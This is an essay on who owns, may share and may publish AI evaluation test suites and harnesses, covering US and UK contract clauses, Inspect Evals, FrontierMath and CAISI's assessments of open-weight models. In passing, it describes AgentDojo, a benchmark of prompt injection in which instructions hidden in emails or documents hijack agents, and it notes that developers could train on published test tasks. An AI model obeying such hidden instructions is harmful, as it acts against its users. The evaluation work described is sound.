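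Most of the tests are adaptations of published ones. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia Impact produced many of them with volunteers, who worked for five weeks in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, adapted a test and compared a model's score with the published result. If the two differed by more than 5%, the team looked for the cause. Such differences were fairly common because the original researchers had not published their exact settings. To save money, volunteers often checked only 10% to 20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would pay for.

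The volunteers were not Crown servants, so they own the copyright in their adaptations unless they signed it away. The people who wrote the original questions also keep their copyright. An open licence on the adapting code gives no rights in those questions, so a company that wants to resell a test from the collection should also check the terms of the original dataset.

UK AISI has paid for the collection's maintenance through contracts with Arcadia Impact that began in January 2025, while the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. The project now accepts code only from pre-approved contributors, though anyone can report a fault and upload the logs that demonstrate it.

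Evaluators can also list a test in the project's register, with a link to their own copy of the code. A firm may prefer listing a test to donating it, because the firm keeps control of the code and chooses the licence.

### Adoption

| Date | People who had contributed to Inspect | Tests in Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | More than 50 | Dozens |
| June to July 2025 | More than 100 from outside | More than 70 |
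| June 2026 | More than 240 | More than 200 |

The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that other government institutions use Inspect, and that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has built an open-source platform on it for running tests in the cloud. Husain lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the developers of Grok among Inspect's users.

Ecosyste.ms recorded 1.9 million downloads of the package in a single month in 2025. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this figure does not measure the number of users. The number of forks, which are separate copies people make to change the code, may be more informative. It rose from 286 in August 2025 to 550 in June 2026. The later figure is from Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects.

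### The rights a government needs

A government cannot grant the public rights that it does not hold. The MIT licence lets anyone do almost anything with a program, so a government needs nearly as broad rights to release contractor-written code under that licence.

| Government's position | Can it release the code under the MIT licence? |
|---|---|
| It owns the copyright | Yes |
| US government employees wrote the code | It can publish the code, but has no US copyright to license |
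| It has unlimited rights | Yes, though the evaluator remains the owner |
| It has the standard civilian licence that follows copyright permission | No |
| It has government-purpose rights | No, until they become unlimited |
| It has restricted rights | No |
| The evaluator consents | Yes, for everything the evaluator has the power to license |

A buyer that owns the code written for it may still be unable to release a complete harness. The European Commission's standard contract and the British Short Form Contract give the buyer ownership of new code but only a narrower licence to the evaluator's pre-existing code. The buyer could therefore publish a new scoring module but not the older harness that the module needs. Buyers can avoid this problem by asking for the module to run on a harness that is already public, such as Inspect.

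A US agency that releases code under unlimited rights could not sue someone who removed the notices, because only the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee can bring an infringement claim. This hardly matters for a licence with as few conditions as MIT's. But an agency that wanted to enforce a copyleft licence would need the evaluator to assign it the copyright.

A civilian agency that lets an evaluator assert copyright in a new harness can accidentally give up its right to distribute the harness to the public. A contracting officer who wants a public release should settle the terms of release before granting permission, for example by agreeing only if the evaluator publishes the harness under a named licence by a fixed date.

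Government-purpose rights exclude commercial use, so the defence department cannot rely on them to issue a licence that lets anyone sell the program. Banning commercial use in a public licence would not be enough, because the public could still use the code for private purposes unrelated to the government. Public downloads would also conflict with the nondisclosure agreements that outsiders must normally sign. The department can wait for its rights to become unlimited or ask the evaluator to agree to an earlier release.

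The evaluator's consent is often the simplest solution, but it covers only the rights the evaluator holds, so the evaluator has to check any code that came from freelancers or other projects. Inspect depends on 41 other packages, which users download separately and which keep their own licences. An evaluator that instead copied copyleft code into its harness might have to release the whole harness under that code's licence.

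Patents are another reason to choose the licence carefully. The MIT licence does not mention them, whereas the Apache 2.0 licence expressly lets users use the contributors' relevant patents. An agency that knows an evaluator has patents on its testing methods might therefore ask for Apache 2.0.

### American policy on sharing code

American law pushes agencies harder to share code with one another than with the public. In 2016 the White House budget office (OMB) asked them to publish at least 20% of their new custom code during a three-year pilot. The SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires agencies to make custom code available to other federal agencies and to obtain contract rights that let the whole government run and modify it. The Act sets no quota for publishing code, and an agency can comply by using a private repository.

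The Act covers code that contractors write at full federal expense, but not commercial software. It exempts classified code, code written mainly for national security systems, and code from intelligence agencies, among other things. A harness that an evaluator writes specifically for CAISI would be hard to describe as commercial software, even if NIST bought the work as a commercial service, because no other customer could have bought the same program.

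The Act requires contracts to secure fewer rights than a public release needs, so an agency that negotiates only for those rights may later find that it cannot publish. A licence limited to government use would let every agency run and change a harness, but would not let any of them release it publicly under the MIT licence.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, goes further for AI. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, agencies are to keep the ability to reuse and share AI code and models as far as the law permits, including by publishing the code as open source. The memorandum exempts national security uses and makes exceptions where a law or contract prevents sharing, or where release would put security, privacy or an agency's work at risk.

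Agencies can bring themselves under the exception for contracts by accepting a narrow licence that does not let them publish. Whether a harness counts as AI code is also debatable, because it tests models and need not contain one. The companion memorandum, M-25-22, may have more effect on evaluation contracts. It tells agencies to state clearly what each side owns and to fit the licence to the intended use. An agency that intends to publish a harness has good reason to say so in the solicitation, so that bidders can account for it in their prices.

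### Two American releases

The Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) publishes Python tools for testing AI models, mainly models that interpret images. Its suppliers include the software company Kitware and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre. One of the laboratory's contributions, MAITE, defines common interfaces so that tools from different suppliers work together and the Pentagon can replace one without discarding the others. MAITE carries MIT's copyright notice and the MIT licence, so the public gets permission to use the code from the organisation that wrote it. The Pentagon can release a tool this way without owning it.

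In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, took the cheaper route of adapting a public test. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, measures whether instructions hidden in an email or document can hijack an AI agent that reads it. The institute converted the test to run on Inspect, added new attack scenarios and published the result. The researchers had released AgentDojo under the MIT licence, so the institute didn't need a contract to adapt and publish it. US copyright doesn't cover what the institute's own employees added, and the researchers still own the rest.

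CAISI also built its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in the British collection, Inspect Evals, according to Michael Schmatz of UK AISI. He said this in a statement for a funding appeal on the donation site Manifund.

### Benefits and costs of release

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception and similar behaviour, had built its own harness and run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it explains why it switched to Inspect. Converting its tests to its partners' systems had been painful, and several organisations were solving the same technical problems separately. Apollo expected to lose some control over the design, wait longer for new features and spend weeks moving its existing tests. After a three-month trial, it concluded that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

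The Inspect team sometimes added a feature by the morning after Apollo asked for it, and this speed helped reassure Apollo. A government that only posts its code online would not provide this kind of support. Much of the benefit of an open harness comes from continuing work that somebody has to pay for.

The Manifund appeal shows how limited that funding can be. By September 2025, Arcadia Impact had done about £110,000 of work on Inspect Evals. It asked UK AISI for enough money to double its staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3. The institute's budget was tight and the price now had to include VAT, so the team shrank to 1.2 instead. That left it about a third short of the engineering hours it needed to answer most requests within three days. Private donors gave another $50,000.

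Six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI had already sent detailed feedback to the maintainers, who summarised the problems. Some tests crashed, others silently gave wrong results, and many were hard to run at scale. Staff had to repeat quality checks because they did not trust the code. The maintainers were asking for money, so they had a reason to stress these faults, but the sums involved were far smaller than the cost of getting a pre-release test of a major model wrong.

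Open code does let outsiders find such faults. Art O'Cathain, a software engineer at UK AISI, says in the appeal that bug reports from Inspect Evals users have helped guide the development of Inspect itself. But sharing code also spreads the mistakes that nobody finds. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can become a single point of failure, and that evaluators who all use the same tests may overlook the same dangers. An agency making an important decision could reduce this risk by having a second team write an independent test for the same ability.

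Open-source release also makes a government less dependent on one supplier. Inspect Evals has a new maintainer, and the creator of Inspect now runs a separate nonprofit, but UK AISI can still use and change both programs. If an evaluation firm had owned them and licensed them narrowly, the institute might have had to accept the firm's prices or build replacements.

Open-source release mainly costs evaluators revenue. A firm that earns most of its income from harness licences cannot easily compete with free copies of its own program, and the MIT licence lets a rival sell an improved version. Such a firm will probably ask for more money up front or keep its best code out of the contract. Evaluators that mainly sell tests and expertise lose less. Their customers still have plenty to buy, because serious testing also needs secure places to run untrusted code, controlled access to models and a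 lot of computing power. The Engineering Playbook, a public guide UK AISI released in June 2026, covers these needs. Since Inspect is already free, a new general-purpose harness may not have been worth much as a product anyway.

The objection that release helps developers train for the test applies much more to test suites than to harnesses. A harness reveals how testers phrase instructions and which tools they provide, and a developer could tune a model to those conditions. But a developer can use a published task with an automatic scorer for training almost as is, by having a model attempt it thousands of times and rewarding each success.

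Jay, the head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggests that anyone considering publishing a test should first ask whether they would mind AI companies training on it. Jay thinks they might well mind if the test covers difficult mathematics, but might want companies to train on a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty.

A licence cannot do much to prevent companies from training AI models on published test tasks. A clause against it would stop the licence from being open source by the usual definition, which rules out restrictions on how people use a program. The clause would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders rarely know what a company has trained on. A government that wants to keep a test useful has to withhold the tasks, but it can still publish the harness that runs them.

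## Reusing a test suite across agencies, contractors and AI developers

A government that withholds a test suite from the public may still want to share it with a few others. Suppose an evaluator has delivered a secret set of biology questions to a US agency, with the answer key and scoring software. Another agency may want to run the test, an allied government may ask for a copy, and a rival evaluator may win the contract to maintain it. The original evaluator may want to sell the suite to a second customer, and the developer of a model under test may ask to see it.

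The table shows what each kind of rights permits. Government-purpose rights exist only in defence contracts. The last column assumes the buyer owns the whole suite, including the parts the evaluator had already built.

| Reuse | Unlimited rights | Government-purpose rights | Limited rights (questions) or restricted rights (software) | Buyer owns the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another US agency runs it | Yes | Yes | Questions, yes; software, only within strict limits on copies and computers | Yes |
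| A rival contractor maintains it | Yes | Yes, for government work and under a duty of secrecy | Only under an exception or with the evaluator's permission | Yes |
| An allied government runs it | Yes | Yes, for government purposes | Questions, under some exceptions; software, only with permission | Yes |
| The evaluator sells it to a second customer | Yes, but the government can give it away | Yes, with exclusive commercial rights until the period ends | Yes | Only with the buyer's permission |
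| The tested developer gets a copy from the government | Yes | Only for government work | Only with the evaluator's permission | Yes |

### Other agencies, maintainers and allies

A second US agency can normally use the questions under any of these licences, because even limited rights cover use throughout the government. Privately funded software, such as a test harness, is harder to share because restricted rights limit which computers may run it. Under the codified defence definition, an agency may transfer a restricted program to another agency only if the first agency destroys its own copies. If both agencies want to run the test, they need a wider licence for the harness, unless the questions also work with a public harness such as Inspect.

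The suite also needs maintenance, because even carefully checked tests contain mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. An agency whose evaluator has closed, or now charges too much, needs another firm to make repairs like these.

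An agency with unlimited rights can hire any firm. With limited rights, it generally cannot show the questions to a rival of the original contractor unless the contract lists an exception. The codified FAR suggests several exceptions, including one for support contractors. The codified defence rules have a built-in exception for support contractors, but it covers only independent advisers with no ties to the original contractor's direct competitors, so a rival evaluator would not qualify. The codified rules are looser for restricted software, which service contractors may use to diagnose and correct faults. Agencies using the new combined defence clause should check its wording on both points.

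A new maintainer of a test suite needs the original reviewers' notes as well as a licence. To correct a virology question, for example, it has to know which papers support the answer and why the reviewers accepted it. An agency that wants to be able to change suppliers should therefore list those notes as a contract deliverable.

Unlimited rights would let CAISI give the suite to UK AISI, and government-purpose rights would let the defence department give a suite to an ally for government purposes. Under the codified rules on limited rights, a civilian contract can also allow release to a foreign government for information or evaluation if this serves US interests, and the defence definition allows much the same without a special term. The European Commission could give CAISI new questions that the EU owns, but generally not an evaluator's older ones, which the Commission holds under a narrower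 licence.

### Selling the same test twice

Under the standard US licences, the evaluator can keep selling the suite, but a second customer will pay less for it if the government's rights let an agency give it to anyone.

SecureBio, which has awards from both CAISI and the European Commission's AI Office, has reason to keep ownership of its existing tests. It is supplying one of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, for the EU contract under licence terms that its announcement does not describe. If it had assigned the test to its first customer, it would have needed that customer's permission to offer it to the next.

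Reusing a test suite also benefits later buyers. Suppose a test costs $600,000 to build. A buyer that wants to own it has to cover the whole cost and probably compensate the evaluator for lost sales. If the evaluator keeps the test and licenses it to three buyers, each could pay $200,000 plus a share of the evaluator's profit. Later buyers can start sooner, use questions that earlier customers have checked, and compare their scores directly with those customers'. In return, they give up exclusive use, and each additional copy increases the risk that the questions will leak.

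### Giving the test to the developer

An agency with unlimited rights can give the suite to the developer of the model it is testing. The developer could then reproduce a bad result and fix the cause, but it could also train on the questions. Under government-purpose rights, which are narrower, the defence department could probably let a developer run the suite as part of a government evaluation, but not let it use the questions to improve a commercial product.

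The evaluator could also sell the developer a copy, and the standard clauses for US civilian and defence contracts do not generally prevent this. An agency that wants to keep the questions away from developers needs a specific contract term that binds the evaluator. It also needs one that binds the developer, because running the test through a developer's ordinary online service sends the questions, though not the answers, to the developer's computers.

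### Lock-in and memorandum M-25-22

An agency is locked in when switching suppliers would cost so much that it has to accept its current supplier's terms. The main federal policy on lock-in for AI is OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025). It applies to contracts from solicitations issued 180 days or more after 3 April 2025, and to options that agencies exercise on older contracts after that point.

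Besides clear ownership terms in each contract, the memorandum requires agencies to update their own procedures for setting such terms. They should also standardise the terms across contracts where they can. The procedures have to address four matters that would be useful in an evaluation contract:

- The licence should fit the intended use and avoid lock-in.
- The components needed to operate and monitor a system should stay available to the agency for as long as it needs them.
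- The supplier may keep government data only when the contract reasonably requires it.
- The supplier may not use non-public government inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

For a test suite, "components" would include the answer key, the scoring software and any simulated environment. If the evaluator hosts the environment on its own servers, the agency could own every question and still be unable to run the test after the contract ends. OMB also lists protections such as knowledge transfer, transparent pricing, and rights to code and models produced under the contract. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the supplier on the data format and any date when access will expire.

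However, the memorandum probably does not cover much of CAISI's work. It governs purchases of AI systems and services, a term that includes software "established primarily" for researching or developing AI, and a harness could fit that description. But OMB excludes agencies' development of methods and metrics for testing AI if these are for the general public or the government as a whole. That exclusion would normally cover a test of whether new models can help someone make a pathogen, but not a test that one department commissions to check its own benefits chatbot.

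The policies also appear narrow in scope. In *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*, Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Covington & Burling, describe them as aimed at software that agencies use primarily for its AI capabilities, and a harness may have no such capabilities. The memorandum also excludes the intelligence agencies and AI for national security systems. CAISI can still choose to copy its terms, which would be a sensible starting point.

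The memorandum matters more directly when an agency tests AI it is buying. The agency must use data it has defined itself for independent evaluations, and the supplier should not have access to that data, so the agency cannot give the developer its live test suite in advance. The ban on training with non-public inputs also gives the agency a contractual claim if the developer trains on questions it receives during the test.

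### GSA's AI contract clause

GSA's March 2026 draft clause for AI purchases, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, claimed government ownership of custom developments and of government data, which included all benchmarks and test data "developed or used by the Government" to assess the AI system. Read literally, this would have made the government the owner of an evaluator's private test once an agency had used it on a chatbot. But the clause was for the AI supplier's contract, and it could not have transferred the copyright of an evaluator that never signed it.

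GSA revised the draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors would keep their "Background Data", such as existing reference materials and knowledge bases, but would still assign custom developments to the government as soon as they created them. The government would have to show suppliers its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action.

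The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. It extends Background Data to material a contractor develops independently of the contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause still allows the government to run automated assessments of the models it buys.

The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It would therefore not normally cover an order for written questions, even if the evaluator used a chatbot internally to draft them. It might cover a hosted testing service that uses a language model to mark answers, because it extends to products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. An evaluator selling such a service through a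 GSA contract should identify its private questions as Background Data before starting work.

### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

The same problems arise between private parties. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, and Epoch presented the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder. Their agreement barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role without its permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model that December, but Epoch still did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them.

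In January 2025, a critic argued in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

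Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, many of whom did not know that an AI company was paying. The agreement had not prevented Epoch from telling them this. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access terms before they took part.

OpenAI would receive the problems in the holdout set but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper test would use problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. Withholding the solutions stops a developer from copying them into its training data, but the developer could still hire mathematicians to solve the problems, or train on similar ones, so Romer's version would be the stronger safeguard. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but the scores were less convincing because other developers and the public had no good way to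 check.

Epoch kept ownership of its next benchmark, a set of unsolved research problems developed with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Epoch publishes the problems and charges for access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced the pilot, commits Epoch to granting access uniformly and never exclusively. If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and all three have joint publication rights. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

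These terms let an evaluator take a developer's money without giving the developer control over the test. They would work less well for a biology test than for a test of unsolved problems, because the answers to biology questions already exist and a developer could train on them. A government buying an existing test should ask who paid for it, who owns it and which developers have seen any part of it.

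### How broad should the government's rights be?

The case for broad rights is strongest when the government has paid for all the work. If CAISI funds a test and another agency has to buy it again, taxpayers pay twice. Broad rights also let an agency replace a poor maintainer and give allies copies without having to find the evaluator and negotiate each time. A small evaluator may not be around to negotiate with after a few years.

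Suppliers reply that broad rights make government work less attractive. In the debate over GSA's clause, the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed a narrower government licence in the June draft but also asked for narrower ownership provisions. The software industry group BSA also asked GSA to change how the clause allocated ownership and licences. An opinion article, IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026), called the government's claim to own all outputs and logs "commercially unworkable". PSC and BSA represent companies that would gain from narrower government rights, and all three sources discuss AI products, so they are only indirect evidence about test suites.

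A consultancy that writes questions to order and bills by the hour loses little when the government takes broad rights, but a specialist that has spent years building a private question bank could lose much of its future income. The specialist may therefore raise its price, withhold its best questions or not bid. Agencies that test for biological threats need these specialists, and there are few of them. An agency that demands unlimited rights in every contract could therefore end up with a worse test.

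One remedy is for an agency to ask each bidder to price the rights separately, with a base price for the agency's own use and optional prices for sharing with other agencies, sharing with named allies, and unlimited rights. If unlimited rights cost $250,000, for example, the agency can decide whether it needs them. It should get these prices while bidders are still competing, since the winner will have little reason to offer good terms later. The options need to stay open long enough for the agency to learn whether the test is any good.

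Escrow would protect an agency if it loses its supplier, and the defence department's guidance already suggests it for source code. The deposit has to include the answer keys, the test environments and every update, and somebody should check that the suite runs from the deposited files alone. Events such as missed maintenance should trigger release, not only bankruptcy, because American bankruptcy law restricts terms that take effect when a company becomes insolvent. Escrow does not by itself let the agency share the test with anyone, so the contract must also state what the agency may do with the files after release.

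The parties can also delay the broader rights, as the defence rules do, but for less than five years. An evaluator might accept 18 months of narrow rights, followed by government-purpose rights, if it expects to have replaced most of the questions by then.

For a secret test suite, a negotiated licence will often suit both sides better than the standard categories. It could allow all federal agencies to run the suite, a replacement contractor to maintain it under a nondisclosure agreement, and named allied institutes to use it for their own evaluations. The evaluator would keep the right to sell the suite to other governments, but neither side could give it to a model developer without the other's consent. The evaluator would lose some sales because of that restriction, and the agency should expect to pay for it.

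## Who may publish evaluation results

An agency that keeps its test questions secret may still want the public to know how a model did on them. The evaluator may want to publish the same result to build its reputation, while the model's developer may want it kept private until the model is on sale.

Publication depends on who owns the report and transcripts, who may release them, and whether anyone can be forced to. Ownership does not always determine who may publish. For example, OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems it had commissioned, but Epoch AI could publish any company's scores on them. A defence contractor can own the copyright in its report and still need an official's permission to show it to anyone.

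Ownership matters least for the scores because copyright does not cover them. Anyone who wants to control them has to rely on a contract or on laws that protect confidential information.

### The civilian default

Under paragraph (d) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's general data clause, 52.227-14, the contractor may use, release and publish any data "first produced or specifically used" in performing the contract. It does not need permission or have to give notice. An evaluator working under this clause could post its scores and transcripts on the day it finishes testing. The Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, lists the clauses it changed in the FAR overhaul in *Attachment A* (2026), and this one is not among them.

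The words "specifically used" extend the right to material that the evaluator did not write. If an agency gives an evaluator 500 secret questions to run on a new model, a literal reading of paragraph (d) would let the evaluator publish them. The agency therefore needs to mark the questions as restricted or forbid publication in the contract.

Paragraph (d) has three exceptions. Federal law, such as export control or national security rules, may prohibit the release. The contract may expressly restrict it. And an evaluator that needs data with restrictive markings to do the work must obey the markings unless the contracting officer authorises otherwise in writing.

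The exception for markings works better for a developer's technical manual than for a model's replies. The developer can mark the manual before the agency passes it on, but the evaluator receives thousands of replies, usually unmarked, and arguably produces them itself by running the test. A developer that wants to keep the transcripts private needs its own agreement with the evaluator or an express term in the evaluator's contract.

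The right to publish is separate from the right to claim copyright. An evaluator may post its findings on its own website, but it probably needs permission to claim copyright in the post, because a web post is not similar enough to a journal article. An evaluator that claims copyright must acknowledge the government's sponsorship and give the contract number. The clause does not require the agency to name the evaluator when publishing the scores.

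### Contracts that require permission

Under the overhauled Part 27 of the FAR, agencies can set tighter limits than the default on what a contractor does with new data. The agency's own supplement to the FAR must provide for these limits, and the contract must state them. An evaluator that receives an unusual publication ban can therefore ask which part of the supplement authorises it.

Universities have more protection when they contract with agencies for basic or applied research. Agencies may not restrict reporting of unclassified results except as federal statutes provide, though they may restrict the release of software meant for practical use. This protection would probably cover a university that develops a new way to measure deception in models. A university that runs a standard test on a chatbot an agency is about to buy would have a weaker claim, because such testing is closer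 to a service than to research.

NASA's version of the clause, in FindLaw's copy from January 2025, bars contractors from publishing new software or releasing it to others unless the contracting officer authorises this through a contract modification. Contractors may still give the software to another federal agency for government purposes. An evaluator working for NASA could therefore publish its scores and give its harness to CAISI, but it could not post the harness online without that authorisation.

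The Federal Acquisition Regulation supplement for USAID, the US foreign aid agency, keeps the contractor's normal right to publish data from work in the United States but requires written permission to publish data from work overseas. An evaluator that tested a health chatbot with patients in Kenya would need permission to publish the results, even if it could freely publish results from the same test in Ohio. The State Department took over USAID's remaining programmes in July 2025, so the requirement now matters mainly for older contracts.

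FAR's *Rights in Data-Special Works* (2007) clause reverses the default by requiring written permission to use or publish new work. According to PilieroMazza, no rule now prescribes the clause. But section 27.409(e) of the overhauled Part 27, as posted on the government's acquisition site, still directs contracting officers to use it for data meant mainly for internal use, or where the government has a specific need to limit distribution.

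The listed examples of special works include data whose early release could prejudice an agency's later purchases or its regulatory or enforcement work. A comparison of chatbots that an agency may buy seems to fit this example. But the exclusion for a contractor's own experimental work applies to special works too, and an evaluator could argue that testing a model is an experiment.

#### The defence disclosure clause

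Defence contracts can be stricter. DFARS clause 252.204-7000, in its codified text as of December 2025, forbids contractors to release "any unclassified information" about the contract or a related programme to anyone outside their organisation. That covers scores, transcripts and methods, and would stop an evaluator from sending a model's results to the model's developer. The department's class deviations may have changed this wording since then.

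The DFARS clause allows release if the contracting officer has approved it in writing, if the information is already public, or if it comes from fundamental research. US policy defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. To qualify, the project must not involve covered defence information, a category of sensitive but unclassified material. The parties must also have negotiated the project's scope as fundamental research, and the contracting officer must have confirmed that status in writing.

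An evaluator therefore has to settle with the agency whether a test counts as fundamental research before publishing the results, and preferably before work starts. The Department of Defense (2013) added its guidance on fundamental research in a rule that took effect that August. It had first proposed the change in 2011 as part of a wider rule on safeguarding unclassified information.

The table shows what an evaluator may publish without asking, assuming that no other law or agreement stands in the way.

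| Contract term | Scores and transcripts | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| General civilian clause | Yes | Yes |
| University research under a civilian contract | Yes, if unclassified | Yes, unless the agency restricts it |
| NASA's version | Yes | No |
| USAID's version, work in the US | Yes | Yes |
| USAID's version, work overseas | No | No |
| Special-works clause | No | No |
| Defence disclosure clause | Only if already public or confirmed as fundamental research | The same |

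### What the developer can keep confidential

A developer that opens an unreleased model to testers usually wants a confidentiality agreement first. The agreement may cover the model's existence, its release date, its replies and any weaknesses the testers find. It may also give the developer time to read a draft report, or a veto over publication. A developer that has signed only with the agency depends on the agency to impose matching terms on its contractors.

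The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal staff to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that they receive through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act applies to government officers and employees. For an evaluator's staff, who are normally neither, the main risk is a lawsuit over the confidentiality agreement or over theft of trade secrets.

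The Act does not give a developer the right to sue. But the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company can challenge a planned release under the general law on agency decisions. A developer that learns of a forthcoming report could therefore ask a court to block the parts that contain its confidential information.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets a federal laboratory work jointly with an outside organisation, carries its own statutory protection. NIST has announced one between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit. The agency may not disclose confidential business information that it gets from its partner. For up to five years, it may also protect results of the joint work that would have counted as confidential business information had the partner supplied them. If a developer gives access under a CRADA, test results could qualify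 for that protection even though government staff produced them.

### Requests for information

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, so a result can become public even if the agency and the developer both want it kept private. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and any confidential commercial information it obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

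A developer's notes on an unreleased model plainly fit that description. A score measured by CAISI staff fits less well, because CAISI created it rather than obtaining it from someone else. CAISI could argue that releasing the score would reveal information the developer shared in confidence. If an outside evaluator ran the test, CAISI did obtain the score from someone else, though not from the company that wants it kept secret. Other exemptions protect classified information and many internal drafts.

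FOIA Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. However, courts have generally read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least the same material, so an agency usually may not release it voluntarily. Agencies normally notify the company before releasing information that might qualify for the exemption, so the company has time to object.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only agency records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private grantee's research data were not agency records, even though the agency had paid for the research and had the right to obtain the data. By the same reasoning, transcripts that stay on an evaluator's servers are probably not agency records. If an agency lists the transcripts as a deliverable so that it can check the scores, it also makes them subject to FOIA requests.

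British disclosure law covers more of contractors' files. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to information that someone else holds on a public authority's behalf. UK AISI is part of a government department, so a request to the department could cover transcripts that an evaluator stores for the institute.

Section 41 of that Act exempts information the authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. As in the United States, the confidentiality exemption fits a developer's own documents better than scores the institute measured itself. The institute would more likely rely on section 43 to withhold the scores, but it would then have to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. That public interest would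 be strong if the institute found that a widely used model gives dangerous help, although the institute could also invoke national security.

### Findings from pre-release access

Little is public about the terms on which CAISI and UK AISI may publish what they learn from unreleased models. In its description of CAISI, NIST mentions the center's voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations but does not say who approves a report or how long a developer has to comment.

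In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They published reports on both, but only after the developers had released the models. In May 2024 UK AISI published results for five models identified only by colours, so readers learned what the models could do in general but could not tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

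Other findings have appeared in system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. A developer can summarize a government's tests there, so the public reads about them in a document the developer controls. UK AISI said early on that it would keep details of its methods confidential and publish selected results, without proprietary or sensitive information. That policy does not require the institute to publish anything about a particular test.

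### Tests of openly released models

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can download the model and test it without the developer's help, but the licence can still restrict publication of the results. Some database companies have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests, in terms known as DeWitt clauses after a computer scientist whose benchmark embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. If an open model's licence has no such term, the developer has no contract that lets it control what testers publish.

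CAISI published assessments of two Chinese open-weight models in 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and released its findings on 1 May. It finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model came out, and published the assessment nine days later (CAISI, 2026). It ran both models on cloud servers it controlled. For the July assessment, it did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, so neither company had to see the test questions.

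Both assessments contradicted the developers. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which addresses the suspicion that it chose the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted the results, then converted the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high.

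CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers safeguards, for which Z.ai had reported no results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused on ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

The two publications give scores for each benchmark, the computing budgets and the software used to run the agents, which came from Inspect. The July assessment also includes a special prompt from Z.ai for mathematics questions. Scores fell by 5% to 10% without it. CAISI disclosed less about its private tests.

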